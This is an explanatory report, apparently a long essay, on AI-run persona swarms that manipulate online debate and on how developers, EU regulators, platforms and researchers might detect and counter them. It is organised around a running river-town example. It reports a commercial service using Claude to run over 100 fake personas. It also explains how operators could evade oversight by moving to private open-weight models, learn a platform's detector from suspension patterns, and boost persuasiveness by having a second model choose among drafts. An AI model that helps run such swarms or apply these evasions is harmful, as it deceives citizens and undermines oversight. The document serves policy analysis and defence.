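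A resident who learns to ignore every unfamiliar account will mostly be ignoring real people. Schroeder and colleagues warned in their preprint, but not in the published article, that attackers could exploit the alertness prebunking creates to spread more doubt. It might be safer to teach people to treat the number of comments as weak evidence of what the town thinks, and to judge each argument on its merits. Researchers would have to test this approach in groups with and without a swarm.

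### Can developers immunise models?

The *Science* article also mentions "model immunization" but doesn't explain it. Shaina Raza and colleagues proposed one version in 2025. Developers would train a model on a small set of false claims, each labelled as false, to teach it to reject similar ones. This is meant to work like a vaccine, which exposes the body to a weakened germ.

This could help against operators who fill the web with material for future models to learn from, as the Pravda network seems to do. Findings differ on how much models need such help. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found disinformation in only 5 per cent of answers. They found references to Pravda sites mainly on subjects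 that better sources had barely covered. If they are right, publishing reliable information on neglected subjects may protect chatbots better than special training would.

Immunisation also requires somebody to decide which claims are false, a role that Schroeder and colleagues hoped to avoid by judging behaviour. Fabricated stories about a war would be fairly easy to list, but it would be much harder to list the false claims in a dispute about whether a town can afford a flood barrier. A trained chatbot might give residents better answers, but its training would not affect the contractor's own model.

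### What can developers see on their own services?

An AI developer can sometimes see the operator's instructions, which a social media platform can't. The bus driver and the mother look unrelated on the town's pages, but if the contractor writes both with a commercial chatbot, the two personas and the plan behind them may all be in one customer's account.

Anthropic described such a case in April 2025. A commercial service had used its Claude models to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when an account should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of genuine accounts, but none of their posts went viral. The service was closer to a swarm than an operation that uses AI only for writing, although people still ran it and set its aims.

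OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The total includes scams and hacking as well as influence operations. One operation in its June 2025 report posted about that year's German election and had an X account with more than 27,000 followers. Most of the operations OpenAI has described reached few real people. None of the five cases in its first detailed report on influence operations, in May 2024, scored above 2 on a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads.

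Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the use of Gemini by the influence operations it had identified. Google also owns YouTube, and in the second quarter of 2025 it removed nearly 11,000 channels and other accounts linked to state-backed campaigns, including more than 7,700 channels linked to China.

These figures don't show how common such operations are, because each company counts only what it has caught, and one counts networks, another personas and a third channels. Follower and reply counts also don't show that anyone changed their mind. The reports are most useful as case studies, because they connect posts to the instructions that produced them, which researchers can't do from the posts alone.

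Open-weight models are the largest gap. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least twelve versions of each reply. A second model then picked the version it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. A contractor who copied the method exactly would therefore still expose part of the operation to OpenAI.

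But the contractor could train an open-weight model to pick the replies instead, perhaps with worse results, and run everything on private computers. No developer could then see the prompts or close the account. As companies ban operators from commercial services more reliably, careful operators will have more reason to switch, and the companies' reports will increasingly describe only the careless ones.

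## What would make platforms search for swarms and disclose what they find?

If a contractor runs language models on private computers, social media platforms hold most of the remaining evidence of a swarm. They can see which accounts share a device, when each logs in and how it pays for advertisements. But Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will fully use this evidence voluntarily, because fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

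Personas can increase a platform's advertising revenue by making real people more active, even though advertisers have reason to avoid a platform full of fakes. When the persona posing as a mother in the river town asks what else the flood-barrier money could buy, dozens of residents reply and see advertisements as they do. The platform earns money from those residents even if it never charges an advertiser for reaching the persona.

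The authors add that users can't move to a cleaner platform if they can't tell which one is clean. Several platforms publish counts of removed accounts, but these are little help. If one platform has 10,000 fake accounts and removes 2,000, while its rival has 4,000 and removes 3,000, the rival has fewer fakes left (1,000 against 8,000) but reports more removals, so a platform that searches harder can look worse.

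The article proposes seven remedies for this but mostly does not specify who would enforce them. The table lists the most likely enforcement arrangement for each, and the nearest rule in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

| Remedy | Who would act, and on what evidence | What an operator could learn | Nearest rule in the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited bot-traffic figures | Auditors, from a random sample of accounts | Which platforms have the most fakes | Yearly audits, which need not measure this |
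| Constant monitoring | Platforms, from live activity | How often the detector fails, if auditors publish it | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Disclosure of flagged accounts | Platforms, from a detector's result | Which personas look suspicious | Reasons for each restriction on a user |
| Researcher access | Platforms and regulators, from a research plan | What researchers found, once they publish | Article 40 |
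| No revenue for swarm content | Platforms, from a finding of coordination | That the platform has linked an account to a swarm | Reasons for withheld payments |
| Discounted fake engagement | Platforms, from likelihood scores | Little, except by watching how far posts travel | Reasons for demoted posts |
| Delisting | App stores and advertising firms, from an official finding | Which platforms are in trouble | No equivalent |

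### Could audited figures show which platforms are clean?

An auditor could estimate how many fake accounts a platform has, including those it hasn't caught, by investigating a random sample of accounts using the platform's private records. Twitter used to make a similar estimate itself. Based on its reviewers' judgement of a sample, it told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 per cent of the daily users to whom it could show advertisements. Elon Musk disputed the figure in 2022 when he tried to back out of buying the company, and outsiders could not check who was right.

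A platform-wide figure is better suited to crude bots than to swarms. If 1,000 of a million accounts belong to a swarm, a random sample of 9,000 will contain about nine of them. Even if the auditor recognised all nine, the platform-wide figure would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. But in the river town, personas make up 23 per cent of the accounts. A sample of 200 local accounts would measure that share to within about six percentage points, if the auditor could recognise personas.

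Audits would be more useful if they covered particular communities or subjects, such as local groups before a vote. Advertisers could use the results to decide where to spend money. Swarm operators could use them to find the easiest platform to target, but wouldn't learn how to evade its detector.

### What would a duty to monitor add to existing law?

Marcus and colleagues contrast constant monitoring with current practice, in which platforms remove thousands of accounts at once after a campaign has spread. If a town votes in the sixth week, a removal in the seventh would come too late to protect the vote.

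The DSA's heaviest duties apply to services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services. It added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the group in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Companies in the group must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take steps to reduce them. They must consider how fake accounts and automated use affect those risks, so a large platform can't lawfully leave swarms out of its assessment.

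A platform can decide how hard to look for swarms. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general obligation on platforms to monitor what users post or to search for illegal activity. A law that required every platform to scan all its traffic for coordination might conflict with that ban. A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring a result, such as a minimum score on a test, and letting the platform choose the method.

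The DSA's audits don't currently provide such a test. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that auditors have largely checked whether procedures exist. X received the only critical report in the first round and then switched auditors.

A more demanding auditor could plant test swarms and count how many the platform finds. Twenty swarms of ten accounts each would make a better test than one swarm of 200, because accounts run in the same way tend to share weaknesses. If the platform found 8 of the 20, its real success rate against swarms of that kind would probably lie between 19 and 64 per cent. Even from such a wide range, the public would learn more than from a company's statement that it has a detection team.

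The test accounts would have to post among volunteers, or the audit would deceive users as the Reddit experiment did. The auditor could publish the overall score but give details of the missed swarms only to the platform and the regulator, because publishing them would show swarm operators how to avoid detection.

Keeping details private can also protect the company or the regulator from criticism. The Commission refused to release X's report on its compliance with the DSA, and the version X published had parts blacked out. In May 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found that the refusal was maladministration, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The Ombudsman also pointed out that the DSA doesn't stop a company from publishing its risk assessment before the audit is complete.

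### What should a platform tell the owner of a flagged account?

Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic activity, but don't specify who should be told. When swarm accounts are rare, many flagged accounts belong to innocent people, who would be harmed if companies published the name of every flagged account. It would be safer to give regulators the total number of flags, tell users when a flag has consequences for them, and name accounts only after their owners have had time to appeal.

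The DSA already works partly this way. When a platform removes a post, makes it less visible, withholds payment or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must explain which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used software, and how to challenge the decision. The user has six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and software alone can't decide the complaint. The user may also go to an independent dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

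Platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. According to the European Commission (2025), the database tracks moderation almost in real time and has a dashboard and a research interface. A researcher could use it to notice a sudden increase in suspensions, but not to reconstruct a swarm, because the records don't show which accounts acted together.

The duty proposed in *Science* begins with a flag, whereas these DSA duties begin when a platform restricts someone. Under the DSA, a platform can therefore watch a suspicious group for weeks without telling anyone. That gives investigators time to find the rest of the network, but it also lets a company ignore a swarm it knows about without having to report it. A confidential notice to the regulator would reveal such inaction without alerting the swarm's operator.

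Notices to users do alert the operator. Suppose the contractor has half the 300 personas post mainly in the evening and the rest at random hours. The platform suspends 40, and 36 of them are evening accounts. If posting hours made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten million tries. The contractor now knows to change the evening schedule, even if the platform's notices are vague. Suspending all 300 accounts at once would leave none for comparison, but the platform would first have to find them all.

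The DSA doesn't require platforms to explain themselves to ordinary spammers, because it exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content. A campaign against a flood tax isn't clearly commercial, so the contractor could probably demand reasons for every suspended persona.

The contractor could also appeal every suspension automatically. At ten minutes each, 300 appeals would take a moderator 50 hours, and genuine residents would have to wait. A platform could ask people who appeal to prove that they are real, provided they can do so without giving their names. But the forty residents who post the landowner's messages would pass that check, and the platform would then have to decide whether hiding who paid for the messages broke its rules.

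In October 2026, X lost a court case in which it argued that Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had exceeded its powers in dealing with user complaints (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026). The ruling matters beyond Ireland because many of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters there.

### Can platforms remove the profit and the reach?

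Some platforms share advertising revenue with people whose posts attract attention. Menczer writes in Stuff that they do this whether or not the content is real, while also relaxing their moderation. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to pay nothing for content that a swarm has spread. A platform could hold each payment for, say, 60 days to allow time for evidence of coordination to emerge.

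This would hurt operators who live on such payments. It wouldn't affect states or the river-town contractor, who is paid by the landowner. For those operators, the authors propose disrupting the trade in manipulation services. The US Federal Trade Commission took a step in this direction in 2024, when it banned the sale and purchase of fake followers and views for commercial purposes. The rule doesn't cover a campaign that inflates its popularity to win votes.

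Discounting fake engagement could work against all these operators, because every swarm needs an audience. Suppose a post by the bus driver has 50 likes, 40 from other personas and 10 from residents. The engineer's flood maps have 25 likes, all from residents. A ranking system that counts every like equally puts the bus driver first. If it counts each like from a suspected group as 0.3, his total falls to 22 and the engineer ranks first.

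A platform can give less weight to suspicious likes on weaker evidence than it would need for a suspension, because nobody loses an account. The operator also learns much less than from a suspension, since posts fail for many reasons. But if the 40 likes came from real opponents of the tax, the platform would have discounted their views without their knowledge. The DSA requires platforms to give reasons when they demote a post, but it is unclear whether giving less weight to somebody's likes counts as demotion. Platforms would need regular audits of whose engagement the system discounts to find such mistakes.

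### Who would remove a platform from an app store?

The harshest measure proposed is to cut noncompliant platforms off from advertising markets or app stores. The hope is that politicians will find commercial pressure harder to misuse than direct orders.

Apple and Google have shown that they can exert such pressure. In January 2021, they removed the social network Parler from their app stores for failing to moderate violent posts. Apple let it return that spring, after Parler changed its practices, but Google waited until September 2022. However, store owners can have conflicts of interest. Google also owns YouTube, so it could have to judge YouTube's competitors or decide whether to remove YouTube from its own store.

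Commercial enforcement would not keep politicians out of the decision either. In 2024, the US Congress ordered app stores to stop distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The app disappeared from American stores in January 2025 and returned in February, after President Donald Trump delayed enforcement. The case concerned foreign ownership, not swarms, but it shows how much delisting can depend on who holds office.

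Advertisers can act without a law, but they take some risk. X sued an advertising industry group in August 2024, accusing its members of an illegal boycott, and the group's programme on harmful content closed within days. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission approved a merger of two advertising companies on condition that they didn't steer clients' money away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. An agency that avoided a platform because of swarms might have to show that politics wasn't the real reason.

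The DSA has no comparable measure. It allows a temporary ban on a platform only under very strict conditions, which Peers describes as essentially a refusal to remove illegal content, and only with a court's involvement. A poor audit score would fall far short of those conditions.

### What did researchers lose when platforms closed their data?

Outsiders can check a platform's claims about itself only if they can see what happens there. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In November 2023, Reuters reported on a survey of 167 researchers, who described 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform.

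Menczer's group had found the fox8 botnet shortly before this, by searching all of Twitter for one phrase. Menczer writes that researchers no longer have the data needed to detect and monitor such manipulation. Researchers also lost a source of confirmed cases. From 2018, Twitter published the posts of accounts it had linked to state operations, eventually more than 200 million tweets, but it stopped after Musk bought the company in 2022. Di Marco and colleagues used operations exposed by Twitter to study coordination. Operators can learn from such archives what gave earlier campaigns away, but without them outsiders can hardly test a detector on real cases.

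Article 40 of the DSA was meant to restore some access. Section 12 of the article requires the largest platforms to let researchers study data that anyone can see on the service. They must do so without undue delay and, where possible, in real time. X's compliance was so poor that its failures accounted for €40 million of a €120 million fine. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe what the Commission found:

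- For five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none.
- In May 2024, it accepted 4.7 per cent of them.
- It mentioned only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time.
- Its terms forbade researchers to collect public posts with their own software, known as scraping.

X also read the law so narrowly that it could have excluded most research on influence operations. For example, it might have turned away an American studying campaigns against elections in several countries because she was outside the EU, she was studying what users did instead of how X worked, and some of the elections were outside the EU. The Commission rejected all three grounds. Tech Policy Press' *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* reports that no applicant in a tracker of requests to X received direct access.

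Even a researcher with access to a platform's data may not see a swarm. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, Bekavac and Palmieri recorded the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49 per cent of them because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. Accounts in the Fox8 botnet had 74 followers on average, so a follower minimum like this could hide the accounts that a swarm uses.

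Between 18 and 23 per cent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because the platform had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's tool provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a browser, and left out labels showing how the platform had moderated a post. Collecting the comments under a handful of popular posts, where many personas would be, could use up Meta's limit of 1,000 queries a week.

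The best example of a transparency duty exposing an operation involves advertisements. The DSA requires Meta to keep a public archive of advertisements, including audience figures. In April 2024, AI Forensics, a European non-profit group, used this archive to trace pro-Russian propaganda that had reached more than 38 million accounts in France and Germany. Other investigators had described the wider operation, called Doppelganger, in 2022, so the archive mainly revealed its scale. No published case appears to show a DSA duty exposing a network of personas that only wrote posts and comments.

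### How does a request for private data proceed?

The most useful evidence against a swarm, such as shared devices and log-in times, isn't public. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request private data through national regulators. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe what happened to their application.

A three-person team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool didn't deliver reliably, and for private data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on the procedure.

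1. On 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened, the team applied through the Dutch regulator.
2. The Dutch regulator's assessment was only advisory. Because TikTok's EU headquarters are in Ireland, the decision belonged to Coimisiún na Meán, under Irish law.
3. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria.

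The team had failed to prove that its members qualified as researchers, partly because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. They also hadn't given enough detail about their commercial independence, their data security, their need for the data and the periods requested, or how they would publish results without exposing personal information. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise universities to treat an application as a legal procedure for the whole institution and to involve their lawyers and security officers from the start.

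If the regulator had approved the plan, it would have sent TikTok a formal request. TikTok would have had 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it didn't hold the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The researchers would then have worked with the data under agreed safeguards. According to Mondaq, the Irish regulator can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions.

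Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), presented at a conference on search engines.

The procedure may become easier as regulators publish guidance, but it will remain slow. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, and the river town votes in six weeks. Vetted access could help researchers establish what happened afterwards and give them real examples for testing detectors. To catch a swarm during a campaign, they will depend on public data or the platform's own staff.

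### What penalties do platforms face?

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. It can add a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the fine could reach €600 million and the penalty about €1.4 million a day. A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments before the final decision.

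| Company | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and TikTok | Preliminary findings, October 2025 | Obstacles to researchers; for Meta, also its tools for reporting content and appealing |
| X | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | Misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers |
| Meta | Preliminary finding, July 2026 | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook |
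| TikTok | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | "Rabbit holes" of harmful videos in its feed |

None of these cases punishes a company for failing to find a swarm. The finding about X's check marks comes closest. The marks had once shown that Twitter had verified an account, but X sold them without meaningfully checking who was behind the account, so a contractor could buy them to make personas look authentic. In December 2024, after the vote in Romania, the Commission also opened an investigation into how TikTok had handled risks to elections.

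The November case against TikTok could affect swarms indirectly. A Commission official said the case addressed a business model, and colleagues called it EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). If the Commission can make a platform change how it ranks posts to protect users' mental health, it could use the same duty to reduce risk to demand that platforms give fake engagement less weight. TikTok can still contest the findings.

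In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to reduce the risk of certain crimes, including interference by foreign states, with fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. That could cover a foreign swarm, but not one run by a local landowner. A 2025 law lets ministers give researchers a right of access to social media data. An expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

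The United States has no general federal law that requires platforms to open their data or look for swarms. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed giving researchers a right of access, but none of the proposals has passed. Menczer writes that the Trump administration has dismantled federal programmes against foreign influence operations and cut funding for research on such operations.

### Could these duties do more harm than good?

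A government that can punish platforms for tolerating swarms can also use that power against platforms that host its critics. To reduce this risk, Schroeder and colleagues propose judging whether accounts are authentic and independent rather than whether posts are true, auditing the detectors publicly, and applying the rules to parties, officeholders and their contractors as well as to foreigners. Public audits would make biased enforcement easier to notice, but a government could still favour its own side by requiring a detector that wrongly flags its opponents more often than its supporters.

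American law limits what a state can make platforms disclose. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. It left lower courts to decide whether a duty to explain individual removals burdens that expression too much. That year, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to publish the number of automated accounts would probably be easier to defend, because that number is closer to plain fact than a judgement that a group of accounts is "inauthentic".

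Protecting privacy is harder in swarm detection than in most research, because an analyst who receives only totals can't see which accounts behave alike. Replacing names with random codes preserves the pattern, but someone who knows 20 links that a person has shared could probably identify that person. The authors suggest secure facilities where vetted researchers could compare accounts and take out only results about groups. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, says in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms which identify systemic risks will probably also have to assess the effects on data protection.

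Privacy is a weak reason for a platform to deny vetted academics data that it sells to any company. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X withheld access from researchers while selling equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

Small networks might not survive duties designed for large ones. If an audit costs €500,000, a platform with 10 million users pays 5 cents per user, while a volunteer running a server with 1,000 users would pay €500 per user. On a decentralised network, where many independent servers exchange posts, there may be no single company to audit and nobody who can see all the traffic. Schroeder and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could stifle such networks. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users largely spares small networks, but swarm operators may then prefer them, and an operator trying to influence one town doesn't need a large platform.

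The biggest platforms can also resist pressure to search for swarms and disclose what they find. The authors expect this, so they put much of their hope in measures that reduce the rewards for manipulation. But most of those measures also need the platform's cooperation, since only the platform can stop its payments or change its ranking.

X has challenged its fine in court, and in September 2026 the American government announced it would support the company, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In December 2025, the State Department had barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the DSA, and to four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

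X has nevertheless promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop forbidding them to scrape it, under a plan the European Commission accepted in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). National regulators had judged the plan insufficient, particularly its arrangements for an audit. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X agreed to remove the scraping ban from its terms but did not agree to stop blocking researchers' software.

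## What could countries and independent researchers do together?

Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of organisations that would gather evidence of swarms in a common form, check it and publish what they can confirm. A regulator can question only the platforms it supervises, and each platform has data only on its own accounts, so a swarm that operates across several platforms and countries may leave no single investigator with enough evidence to recognise it.

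### How would the observatory work?

The network would consist of academic groups, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and multilateral institutions, which are bodies that several states run together. In the *Science* article, it has four main parts:

- Members receive narrowly defined signals of coordination, in a form that protects users' privacy.
- Vetted researchers analyse data in "sandboxes", closed computer systems that let them take away results but not personal details.
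- Civil-society groups, investigative journalists and whistleblowers add what they have learned by other means.
- For severe cases that cross borders, an impartial multilateral inquiry weighs the claims and publishes a verified report.

National regulators could use such a report as evidence for their own penalties or sanctions, but the observatory couldn't punish anyone. Marcus and colleagues add that it shouldn't decide who is right in a dispute, only whether what looks like a group of independent people is really a coordinated swarm.

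The Science paper doesn't specify what the privacy-preserving signals would contain. A platform might send the size of a suspicious group, the dates it was active and the kinds of behaviour that matched. It might also send coded versions of the phone numbers behind the accounts, so that the observatory could tell whether two platforms were dealing with the same operator.

Hashing phone numbers wouldn't keep them private. A hash function turns a number into a random-looking string, and always gives the same string for the same number. There are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that tried a billion a second could decode any of the strings within ten seconds. A cryptographic method called private set intersection avoids this problem by letting two platforms learn only which numbers appear on both of their lists. An operator who bought separate numbers for each platform would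 still produce no matches.

### How would a case move through it?

The river that floods the town rises in a neighbouring country. Suppose both countries will vote in six weeks on a treaty to build a reservoir upstream. The contractor, who has found a second client, runs 250 personas on a platform in the town's country and 150 on another platform across the border. The personas in each country complain that the other country will get the water.

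| Day | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first platform flags 80 accounts and describes the group to the observatory. | The platform isn't looking, or chooses not to share. |
| 4 | Six coded phone numbers match numbers from the second platform, so the two groups may have one operator. | The second platform doesn't take part. |
| 6–14 | Two research teams examine the accounts separately and rule out shared news as the explanation. | Nobody on the teams reads the neighbouring country's language, or the platforms have deleted the posts. |
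| 18 | A former employee of the contractor gives a journalist an invoice. | Nobody talks, or the invoice is forged. |
| 20–27 | The observatory asks the contractor and the account holders for their side. | Lawyers threaten to sue, or some of the accounts turn out to be genuine. |
| 32 | It reports that 230 accounts had one operator, probably the contractor, and that the client is unknown. | Members disagree about how much proof they need. |
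| Later | A multilateral inquiry investigates who paid. | A government refuses to cooperate. |

This schedule leaves voters ten days to read the report. If every stage took a third longer, the report would appear just after the vote.

Governments have been much slower in practice. Several members of the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, through which the G7 countries share information about foreign threats to democracy, jointly monitored Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. They published their report on 17 April 2026, 201 days after the vote, according to Global Affairs Canada's *G7 Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM) releases report on joint monitoring* (2026). They had consulted the Moldovan government and may have warned it privately, but the public report came too late to inform voters.

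The observatory could publish in stages to save time. By day 14 it could announce that a coordinated group was active, then identify the operator and client later. But an announcement shortly before a vote can itself sway the result, and it would cast suspicion on everyone who sincerely opposes the reservoir.

Canada has tried to settle in advance who decides whether to warn the public about serious interference during a federal election campaign. Since 2019, that has been the job of a panel of senior civil servants. The panel issued no warning in 2019 or 2021, although a public inquiry later confirmed that foreign states had tried to interfere in both elections. The observatory could limit its discretion by promising to publish any finding that two teams had confirmed, whichever side it helped.

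### How could investigators establish who was responsible?

It is easier to show that accounts work together than to show who runs them, and it may be harder still to find out who hired them. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, keeps one of the most detailed public records of such cases. It recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving 10,500 websites and social media channels (EEAS, 2026). Analysts attributed 29 per cent of the incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China. The other 65 per cent showed signs of coordination with channels linked to one of those countries, but the analysts could not say who was responsible.

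They deal with this uncertainty by linking incidents before they name a culprit. If several campaigns share websites, tools and habits, the analysts treat them as the work of one operator, who may remain unknown. The observatory could likewise show that the personas in the river valley belonged to a network that had been active in another country's election, even if nobody knew who had paid for either campaign.

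Suspicion about who paid for a campaign can grow quickly as evidence accumulates, but it can also rest too heavily on one document. Suppose investigators start with a 25 per cent probability that a certain government paid for the campaign against the reservoir. They then notice language mistakes that are four times as likely if that government paid, which raises the probability to 57 per cent. Next, they receive an invoice that names one of its front companies. If such an invoice had a 50 per cent chance of surfacing if the government paid and a 2.5 per cent chance otherwise, the probability would rise to 96 per cent.

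But someone might have forged the invoice to frame the government. If an innocent government faced an additional 10 per cent risk of such a forgery, the probability would be only 84 per cent. Investigators would need to check the invoice against bank records, which an NGO can't demand.

Romania's presidential election shows how much can depend on attribution. In December 2024, the Constitutional Court annulled the first round after officials released intelligence documents that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu, and compared it to Russian operations. The Romanian news site Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, part of the governing coalition, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that benefited Georgescu. The party denied meaning to help him. Russia may still have played a part, but the report showed that a campaign can have more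 than one sponsor and that some of the money may be domestic.

AI developers sometimes have more direct evidence. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) draws on a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The report describes Iranian state propagandists who used the company's Claude model to draft doctrine for influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state news service, who used it to produce articles. The observatory would benefit from such evidence, but Schroeder and colleagues named model providers as a source only in their preprint.

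### What could authorities do with a verified report?

The evidence they would need depends on the action they want to take. A platform can remove the personas under its own rules without knowing who hired the contractor. Police need evidence of a crime, but they don't have to connect it to a foreign state. According to the EEAS, European police arrested seven people in 2025 and dismantled a network behind 49 million fake accounts in Operation SIMCARTEL. Raids on such suppliers can disrupt a swarm even if nobody identifies its client.

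Sanctions are the most demanding option, because the EU can freeze assets, ban travel and cut off services only if it can identify those responsible and all 27 member states agree. If each government had a 97 per cent chance of agreeing and decided independently, all 27 would agree only 44 per cent of the time. Governments bargain with each other, so the real odds may be better. The EU has listed about 150 people and organisations for information manipulation under its sanctions over Ukraine, and more than 50 under a separate set that targets Russia's destabilising activities.

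Schroeder and colleagues want the observatory to inform such decisions without imposing reputational penalties itself. Doing both is hard, because a verified report that names a contractor will damage the contractor's business whether or not a regulator acts. The observatory would therefore need to give those it accuses a fair chance to reply, and to correct its own mistakes publicly.

### Who should run it?

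Descriptions of the observatory differ on who would be in charge. The *Science* paper mainly describes a distributed network, but its closing paragraph expresses hope that governments will launch the observatory. In their essay, Marcus and colleagues reject a government-run "Ministry of Truth" and propose a network of independent academics and NGOs, without mentioning multilateral institutions. These versions are compatible if governments provide money and legal rights but have no say over which cases the observatory investigates or what it publishes.

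An independent body could investigate any government, including those that fund it, and people who distrust the state might be more willing to believe the body's findings. But it couldn't compel a platform to hand over data, and its staff would be vulnerable to lawsuits and political pressure. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that investigated influence operations, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits, congressional inquiries and trouble raising money.

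A state-backed body could use legal powers and intelligence that researchers don't have, and could more easily turn its findings into penalties. But it might have to keep its best evidence secret, and outsiders would reasonably wonder whether it investigated its own side.

Democratic governments have run covert campaigns too. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts, including at least 300 on X, to discredit a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines during the pandemic. An observatory controlled by either the American or the Chinese government would have had a strong incentive to expose the other country's campaigns and little incentive to expose those of its own.

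Having many funders would give the observatory some protection. If ten funders each paid a tenth of the budget, the observatory could survive the loss of any one of them, whereas a government that paid 60 per cent could close it by leaving. Funders could also commit their money for several years, so that none could withdraw it in response to an unwelcome report.

### What did the United States close?

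The American cuts that Menczer mentions in Stuff show how quickly a government can abandon this work. The first office closed just before the Trump administration took power.

- The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its smaller successor in April 2025, and accused it of helping to censor Americans.
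- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.
- In the same month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave.
- In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject. She called it redundant.

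The administration's objection deserves an answer, because an office that tracks foreign propaganda can end up putting pressure on platforms over what citizens say. Limiting investigators to looking for coordination and hidden control would reduce that risk. But closing the offices also removed people who could recognise foreign operations, and other countries lost a partner. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the United States was ending its agreements with European countries to jointly counter foreign disinformation. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, a Helsinki body that provides research and training on threats such as sabotage and disinformation.

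### Do existing bodies already do this work?

The EU comes closest. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, records incidents and in 2025 opened a hub to turn its analysis into faster responses. Analysts found that networks and tactics used against Moldova's 2025 election were reappearing before Armenia's June 2026 election, so sharing evidence from one country could help the next one prepare.

But the analysts can count only the manipulation they can detect. About 88 per cent of the posts and other items they recorded came from X. They attribute this partly to networks of fake accounts on X and partly to easier access to its data, because most other large platforms restrict access to theirs. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 88 per cent of foreign manipulation takes place on X.

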